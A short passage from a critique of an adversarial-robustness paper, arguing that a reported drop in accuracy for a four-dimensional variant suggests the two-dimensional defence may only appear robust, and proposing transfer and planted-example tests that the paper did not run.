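Another result suggests a way to attack the defence. The arrows in the main version rotate in two dimensions. With four dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 92.1%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0.03%. The paper suggests that the constraint of two dimensions makes the network robust, but AutoAttack may simply work better on the four-dimensional version. An attacker could make adversarial images on that version, where the gradients clearly work, and try them on the two-dimensional one. A planted-example test would also show whether the original attack was strong enough. The paper reports neither test, and no independent evaluation appears to have been published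 by early December 2026.
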